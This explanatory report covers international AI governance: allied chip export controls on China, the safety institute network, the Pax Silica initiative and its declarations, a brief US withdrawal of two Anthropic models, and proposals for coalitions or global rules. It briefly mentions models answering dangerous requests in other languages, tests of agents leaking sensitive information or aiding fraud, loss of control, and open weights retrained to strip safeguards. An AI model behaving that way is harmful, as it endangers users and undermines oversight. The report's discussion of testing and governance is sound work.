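In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American rules alone would have done much less to limit China's access to the machines, because Chinese factories could have replaced many American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones. Chip factories need lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind. Japanese companies sell other essential equipment.

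The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, and each then acted under its own law. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands extended its licensing to more of ASML's machines in September. No treaty obliges the three states to keep these controls, but companies that break them face penalties. The three also avoided the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have blocked the change.

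The delay gave Chinese companies time to stock up. In early 2024 China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales, partly because of earlier orders and partly because the rules still allowed sales of older models. Chinese engineers also got more out of the equipment they had, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than many people in Washington had expected. Even so, China has not been able to buy ASML's most advanced machines, and building its own is taking years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype but had not yet produced a working chip with it.

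The controls therefore slowed China but did not stop it. How long they last depends on whether the three governments still trust each other's intentions. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful AI chip than before, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. Although the announcement concerned chips rather than the machines that make them, a Dutch minister could fairly ask why ASML should give up sales while Nvidia gains them. The Atlantic Council notes that Europeans cannot tell whether American controls are meant to protect security, raise revenue or help American industry. European leaders also fear that any part of the policy could change in a deal between Washington and Beijing.

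### The network of safety institutes

Britain and the United States created the first government AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* explains that the institutes cannot strictly regulate companies, but they do research and advise governments on regulation. A network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

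The network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025, and Britain coordinates it. The two founding institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names reflect a political change in both countries, but the network continued its main work of developing better tests.

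Countries need to test models together because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and few institutes have staff who can check more than a handful of languages. In a 2025 exercise, members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. The aim was to learn how to run such tests, not to rank the models. Members found, for example, that testers need to read the steps an agent took as well as its final answer.

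The network cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Institutes get access to unreleased models mainly because developers agree to it, and without a law requiring frontier models to be tested, a developer can ignore the results. If a government passed such a law, using the network's methods would save it a lot of work.

### What the founders of Pax Silica signed

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025. According to the Hudson Institute, he is a former adviser to Palantir's chief executive and wrote a book about technological competition with China. Brussels Report (2026) quotes him as saying that no existing group was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy". He also presented Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose emphasis on "digital sovereignty" he thought would lead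 countries to make duplicate investments.

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration on 12 December. The Netherlands took part in the launch but did not sign, which was awkward for an initiative about chip supply because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The text covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and software. The signatories say they will encourage joint projects, seek to build trusted networks and cooperate on screening foreign investment. They also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from chips to finished models. None of this wording creates a duty that another government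 could enforce.

The declaration is about economic security and says very little about AI safety. It mentions frontier models once, in a list of technologies that states might cooperate on. It calls trustworthy systems essential but does not say how to test them. A government could follow it fully while its companies released models that nobody had checked for dangerous capabilities.

A tougher version of the declaration also circulated, and it appears in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. It refers to "coercive dependencies" where the Japanese text has "excessive dependencies". It would also have members protect technology from "countries or entities of concern", a phrase missing from the Japanese text, and build *only* trusted networks. Later texts use the softer wording, so the partners probably accepted that version. Neither version names China,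 but the tougher one would have made it much harder for a country like South Korea to claim that the initiative was not directed at China, its largest trading partner.

Early reactions were sceptical. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported that Helberg gave journalists few details about what members would have to do, and did not directly answer whether they would have to cut exports to China. One analyst called the initiative "a largely symbolic gesture" and expected any investments to take five to ten years to pay off. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw a clearer change from past policy. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, and Pax Silica instead promised partners access, so far without licensing requirements.

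### From seven members to 26

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India joined in February. The biggest expansion came around its second summit, held in Washington on 25 June. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reported nine new signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Helberg put the total at 24. Taiwan, which is central to chipmaking, takes part but has not signed.

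Pax Silica includes states that are not democracies. Hereditary rulers govern Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, which joined in June, has never held a national election that international observers judged fully democratic. The United States calls its partners "trusted", but their appeal lies in what they can supply. The Gulf states have money and cheap energy for data centres, and Kazakhstan has minerals. Choosing partners this way makes sense for securing supplies, but it would be a weak basis for common rules on matters such as police use of facial recognition, because members' views of individual rights differ widely.

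The European Union joined Pax Silica after an internal argument. France and several other governments asked how the initiative would be run, how it related to the G7 and whether it could limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and investment rules, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join so that Europe would present a united front to Washington. The European Commission confirmed with the State Department that the declaration was not legally binding. This made signing easier, but it also means that Europe cannot legally insist on the access the declaration offers. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission argues that membership will contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty, the idea Helberg had criticised.

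At the June summit, 35 countries also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which went beyond supply chains to regulation. The signatories support "pro-innovation" rules that encourage investment, and plan to help private companies work together on data centres, energy and both open and closed models. They may also jointly export AI technology to other countries. The statement refers to secure and trusted AI but has no commitment on testing or reporting incidents. Helberg said governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", The National reported.

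Washington then considered asking more of the 35 countries. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning them that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese groups, and that joining Pax Silica was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", according to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). China had already launched its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 members, and it soon had 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

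The threat seems to have had little effect. In November The Standard still listed Kazakhstan as a member of both groups. Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance days after signing the newest Pax Silica text, and Singapore discussed AI in healthcare and manufacturing with Beijing. The draft letter warned against joining China's organisation, which neither country did, but neither regards Pax Silica as a reason to stop working with China.

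### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a second declaration in San Francisco with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed that day.

The text, which Tulsa Today published in full with a State Department note, calls economic security "fundamental to national security". Its main addition is a common understanding of what members should protect:

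- Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if losing them would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage", or if their misuse could pose significant security risks.
- Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, energy, communications and digital platforms whose disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm.

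The weights of a frontier model would fit the first definition, because they are software that a rival could steal. A member could use the declaration to argue for better security at AI laboratories, but the text sets no standard for protecting such software. It deals with who controls a technology, so a model that behaves dangerously in its own developer's hands is mostly outside its scope.

The signatories also agreed to set up working groups. The State Department's note proposes five, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in key industries, supply chains, "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The AI security group is the most likely to work on protecting models or sharing warnings about attacks. *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, from Italy's Key4biz, points out that the declaration is not binding and provides no money. The declaration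 also does not decide which country will produce what.

One sign of the negotiations is a footnote saying that, for some participants, "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence.

Chinese official media saw the declaration as an attempt at exclusion. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) said the signatories were building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. Beijing has an obvious interest in making this argument, but some of the American partners' doubts were fairly similar.

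### Why European governments resisted

The EU and its members were missing from the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported three days earlier that several governments objected to turning a supply chain initiative into a wider economic security pact. Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l’UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* sets out their reasons.

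They thought the definitions were too vague and wanted objective criteria, because they feared Washington could otherwise introduce new restrictions and expect its allies to follow. For example, the declaration does not settle whether allies should restrict sales to China of an older ASML machine that makes chips for cars. An American official could say that selling it gives Beijing "undue economic leverage", and a Dutch official could reply that it has no military value.

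The governments also remembered the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip sales to some EU members but not others, although goods are supposed to move freely within the single market. If the United States treated Poland and Germany differently again, the EU might have to choose between breaking American conditions and putting up barriers inside its own market.

A third worry, among European officials, was that the working group on pro-innovation policy would become a place to press for changes to the AI Act. This worry is reasonable, given how often the Trump administration has criticised European technology rules. But a working group cannot amend EU law, and European officials who attended could use it to defend their approach.

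The AI Act has its own legal definition of artificial intelligence, and the Commission asked for a note saying that "superintelligence" meant artificial intelligence in the EU context. The footnote in the final text largely does this, so at least one objection led to a change.

Part of the delay was procedural. EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November, four days before the ceremony, and the Commission still needed permission to sign. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security* reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week, but on 25 November Science and Technology Daily still referred to only nine partners. Europe may well sign eventually, since the text commits it to little.

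### What Pax Silica has produced so far

After a year, Pax Silica has produced mostly plans. PaxPass may be the furthest along. It is a system for moving trusted shipments through customs faster by checking cargo in advance and using AI to assess risk. Focus Taiwan reported that the United States had committed $50 million to it. The project is modest, but its success can be clearly judged by whether goods spend less time in port.

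The most ambitious project is a 1,620-hectare technology hub at Capas in the Philippines. The Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026) describes a site where factories would turn nickel and other minerals into materials for chips. The hub would need a new law. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting the plan as diplomats signed the declaration in California. Indigenous Aeta communities and farmers fear losing their land, and student groups fear being drawn into the rivalry between the United States and China. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. answered on 20 November that "there is no deal yet" and that the site would have no data centres, according to the Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026).

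Even if the hub goes ahead, it will make only a small difference to the underlying problem. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. Building alternatives takes years, and private companies will hesitate to invest if China can cut its prices and put them out of business. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) notes that this is not the first attempt to organise allies around these supply chains.

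### What the Anthropic order showed allies

In June 2026, while it was recruiting members for Pax Silica, the US government cut its allies off from two of the most capable AI models in the world. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The National reported that the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order applied to a German engineer working in Boston as well as one in Berlin.

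The order made no exception for allies. Japan, Britain and Australia had signed a declaration about giving trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but the declaration gave them no right to object. The EU signed it on 25 June, while the order was still in force. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models became available again the next day.

American officials had a security argument. Anthropic said the department had warned that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. Helberg said a careful approach to releases was meant to prevent attacks on "friends and partners around the world". A State Department representative told The National that promoting American technology and protecting it were compatible, and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding. A model that helps criminals break into computers would threaten Japan as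 much as the United States, which is also a reason to consult allies beforehand and to let their security agencies keep using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed how dependence on a model differs from dependence on a chip. If the United States stops selling chips to an ally, the chips already in the ally's data centres keep working. Most users reach leading American models over the internet, so they can lose access within hours. A hospital or ministry that had built its software around Fable would have had to find a replacement at once.

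The Commerce Department can also withdraw the restored access when it sees fit, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. The European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations the model for cybersecurity work. In the meantime, the Commission had access to a similar OpenAI model. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked for trusted partners to help design controls, so that they would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

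Allies have started to adjust. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere benefits from this view because it sells an alternative to American models, but the reasoning applies to any careful buyer. A government can reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier or by using open-weight models, which nobody can take back once they are downloaded. Some of the best and cheapest open-weight models are Chinese, so if American controls are too unpredictable, they could push allies towards the suppliers that Pax Silica is meant to steer them away from.

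The United States could offer a firmer commitment. The AUKUS licence exemption shows that it can write special treatment for allies into its regulations. The Pax Silica texts contain no commitment to a similar rule for frontier models, but such a rule could exempt named government agencies from a sudden cut-off, or require a few weeks' notice except in an emergency.

### What coalitions have done best

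Coalitions of allies have been most effective at keeping a scarce technology away from a rival. The chip equipment controls worked as well as they did because three governments controlled nearly all the important suppliers and could each enforce the rules at home. The early sanctions on Russia had the same advantages. Neither effort needed a treaty or a large membership, and adding countries that make no lithography machines would have done little to strengthen the chip controls.

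Technical cooperation has been the next most successful approach. The safety institutes' joint tests and the AUKUS trials gave experts a specific problem to work on, and the results remain useful when governments change. The groups that adopted general principles have achieved the least, although principles are easy to agree on and can help a smaller country write its first policy.

Pax Silica has a harder task than denying technology to China. China's position in minerals is as strong as the Netherlands' position in lithography, so members have to build new mines and refineries. That takes money, local consent and about a decade of steady policy. The Philippine project shows that signing a declaration isn't enough to secure these.

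None of these coalitions has limited what its own members' companies may develop, and the closest any has come is voluntary testing. The United States led or dominated most of them, and its partners had little power to press it for restraint. An allied group that wanted to make frontier models safer would have to persuade the US government to accept limits on American laboratories.

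## Should rules start with a small group of states or with all of them?

Most people who want international rules for advanced AI hope they will eventually cover the whole world, but they disagree about who should start. Some would begin with democracies, some with the United States and China, some with the UN, and some with countries that have no frontier developers. Small groups have set rules on nuclear exports, missiles and money laundering that many other states later followed. In each case the group controlled something outsiders needed. In AI, controlling chips gives a small group similar leverage, but controlling models gives it much less.

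### Four starting points

In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with other countries in return for their support. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would eventually do better to "give up competing with democracies" and accept the same bargain.

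Amodei's later version, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), puts more emphasis on safety. He wants coalition members to coordinate mandatory tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Members would share chips freely, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. States that are less natural allies could join later if they met the standards. Pax Silica, by contrast, admitted several states for their money, energy or minerals.

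The case for starting with the United States and China is that they build nearly all the leading models. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns against treating AI as a race that only one country can win, because the risks are so extreme. Scher and colleagues similarly make the two countries the only initial members of the council in their draft treaty. The drawback is that other countries would bear the risks of a bad bargain without a vote on it.

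Supporters of the UN route worry most that smaller groups leave out many states. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that the world had no comprehensive and representative framework for AI policy, as Natorski notes. It also found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. A universal rule leaves fewer places for a risky project to move to, and rivals cannot easily dismiss it as a weapon against them. But rules usually require less when more governments have to agree on them, and the first Global Dialogue produced no limits on developers.

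Middle powers could also act together. Schwab and colleagues doubt that these states can write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but think they can build what those treaties would need, such as testing and incident reporting. So far they have mostly written guidance. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions in the study had provisions in at least three of the four areas it covered, but only 22% of the provisions were binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

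According to Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House researchers think meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The Australian portal breach was a small test of this view, and Australia responded mainly by planning national laws.

### A plan with four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines several of these approaches. The plan has four parts:

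- **National regulation** would make developers notify their government before a frontier training run, protect the model's weights and share safety test results. Regulators could later require approval in advance.
- **An International AI Agency** would set common standards, check compliance and help countries share AI's benefits, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement** would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.
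- **A US-led partnership** of allied governments and companies would pool money and resources to train frontier models at secure sites.

A Gulf state that wanted 100,000 advanced chips would first have to regulate its developers and let the agency check that the rules work. If it later shut the inspectors out, it would keep the chips it had but lose access to the next generation. Belfield argues that losing access would hurt because AI chips go out of date quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile. The controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, and a registry could start with reports from six companies.

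The model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost. Belfield compares an allied AI project with private and national ones on seven criteria and ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but the low score for feasibility is easy to believe because the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

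The plan also needs the United States to regulate its own developers, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that Belfield cites as an early step. Withholding chips would put little pressure on the US government. Allies have some leverage, because even the United States relies on Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers, as Mallaby points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. They could threaten to build a joint project of their own, but Belfield considers this second-best, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection.

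China would probably start outside the agency, and Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. The chip agreement would still offer China more than today's export controls do, because China could regain access to chips by showing that it met the standards.

### Three clubs whose rules spread

The best evidence that small groups can set wider rules comes from three clubs that work without a treaty of their own.

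| Club | Founding members | Later membership | What outsiders could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 in 1975 | 48 | Nuclear fuel, reactors and equipment |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 in 1987 | 35 | Missile and space technology; trade with the United States |
| Financial Action Task Force | 16 in 1989 | 40, including Russia, which the others suspended in 2023 | Easy access to foreign banks and investors |

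The Nuclear Suppliers Group relied on its control of nuclear supplies. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London the next year to agree on export rules. In 1992 the group made most nuclear exports conditional on IAEA inspections of all the buyer's nuclear material. India refused, but by 2008 its reactors were short of uranium. In return for an exemption, it agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some under construction, to inspectors, but it kept its nuclear weapons.

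The G7 countries set up the missile regime to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead, and the United States backed it with sanctions. In 1991 Washington sanctioned Chinese companies over missile technology sales to Pakistan. It lifted the sanctions in 1992 after China promised to follow the regime's guidelines, but imposed new ones in 1993 over further transfers. China applied to join in 2004, but the members did not admit it. North Korea, which had little trade to lose, kept selling missiles.

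The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, had the widest reach. In June 2000 it listed 15 uncooperative countries and territories, including Russia and the Philippines. A year later it threatened both with countermeasures unless they passed adequate laws by 30 September 2001. The Philippines enacted its law on 29 September. Russia left the list in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003.

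The list had force because banks face more checks and more legal risk when they deal with a listed country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on even the milder "grey list" cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to the standards, but many enforce them weakly. The threat of being listed had little effect on Iran and North Korea, which sanctions had already largely cut off from foreign banks.

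Rules can therefore spread from a small group when outsiders would lose something by refusing them and can comply without giving up too much. The Philippines had to pass a law, whereas the entente proposed in 2024 would require China to give up a strategic competition. The nuclear case also only partly supports starting with allies, because the Soviet Union, Washington's main rival, helped write the rules.

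### Which levers exist for AI?

Control of the AI chip supply is the strongest lever a small group of states has. Belfield notes that each dual-use item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run the controls by themselves. A supplier could detect smuggling by sending a chip an encrypted challenge and timing the reply, which would arrive late if the chip were further away than its owner claimed. But the controls will become less effective as China builds its own chip industry and developers learn to do more with less computing power.

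Cloud computing is the closest match to banking. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once, without recovering any hardware. If the large providers had to identify their customers and report big training runs, they could play the role that banks play for the Financial Action Task Force. Customers could still move to Chinese providers or build their own data centres, and frequent cut-offs would encourage them to do so.

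Market access puts pressure on companies more than on governments. Researchers disagree about how far it can spread European rules, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code would follow it worldwide because making a different model for each market would cost too much. Christoph is probably right about documentation, and Iradukunda about measures that change how a developer trains a model. A company could also avoid the European rules by keeping a model out of Europe.

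Countries do not yet fear being listed for dangerously weak AI rules, because no body comparable to the Financial Action Task Force publishes such a list. Belfield discusses a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries, partly on the Task Force's model. Certification would need an agreed standard and companies with a reason to act on the results. Chip exporters would have a reason if their governments made sales depend on certification.

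Open-weight models weaken nearly all of these levers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can run the model without permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A coalition could still refuse access to its newest closed models, but a country denied an American model might soon get an equivalent Chinese one.

Chip controls would still limit anyone who wanted to train a frontier model or run thousands of AI agents. But they would do little to stop a small group from running a downloaded model on a few servers, which may be all a terrorist needs. A rule requiring tests before developers publish weights would address that danger more directly, but it would need China's participation because so many of the leading open models are Chinese.

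### Would a coalition speed up the race?

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against the entente strategy. He says that if the West races for AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides lose no matter who finishes first. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a similar trap, in which each government knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other side getting it first.

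Amodei has said he worries about a race too. He told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he adds that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He doubts that anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, although that does not make it wrong.

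China might well race even without a coalition against it. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the main American chip controls. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. If the American lead is about seven months, as Finke estimates, a coalition that wanted to keep three months in reserve could use the other four for extra testing. Amodei wants a delay of a few years, and says that American policymakers have largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation that his plan requires. A coalition would have a better answer to Tegmark if it announced in advance which test results would make its own developers pause.

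### Outsiders who refuse and members who defect

Excluded states can reject a club's rules or start a rival, as China did with its own AI organisation. Belfield expects that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their chip imports, much as some states resent the division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Joining can also feel like submission, and infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* called the EU's membership of Pax Silica a form of vassalage.

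One reply is that a club can publish its standard and apply it to its own members. The Financial Action Task Force does this, and in 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency of company ownership. An AI club that exempted American laboratories would have much less authority.

Whether China could join also depends on the standard members must meet. China could in principle accept a rule on testing models or protecting their weights, but its present government could not accept Amodei's condition on repression. Amodei would not want to drop that condition, because preventing AI-powered tyranny is one of the coalition's aims. A club therefore cannot easily be both an alliance of democracies and the main route to a safety agreement with China.

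Members can also defect. The United States pushed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India in 2008 because it wanted closer ties and trade. In 2020, the United States loosened its reading of the missile rules for large drones after China, which is outside the regime, had sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down. The Pax Silica partners could act similarly, because the San Francisco Declaration, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", and each government still sets its own policy.

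Clubs can discourage defection by writing commitments into national law or giving members a share in a joint project. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system. A leader can discipline a partner by threatening to remove it, but that threat would not help the partners if the leader defected, unless they were prepared to withhold chips or machines themselves.

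### Running several tracks at once

Governments can work through small groups and near-universal bodies at the same time. During the Cold War, the IAEA was open to almost every state, while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their own missiles and the Nuclear Suppliers Group controlled nuclear exports. Belfield notes that the early AI summits also combined a large meeting that included China with a smaller one for American allies.

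Each track suits different rules. The United States and China are best placed to warn each other of accidents and agree on tests for the most capable models. Allies can coordinate chip controls and share sensitive security information. A forum of all states can assess the evidence, spread the benefits and set basic duties that every country can help shape.

The tracks can also interfere with each other. New chip controls could lead China to cancel talks about incidents, and small countries may not have enough officials to attend every meeting. Governments could use progress in an easy forum as an excuse to avoid a harder one.

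Shared definitions and reporting forms would reduce some of this duplication. The United States and China could test a short form for notifying each other of incidents, allied institutes could adopt the same form, and the UN could later include it in a global treaty.
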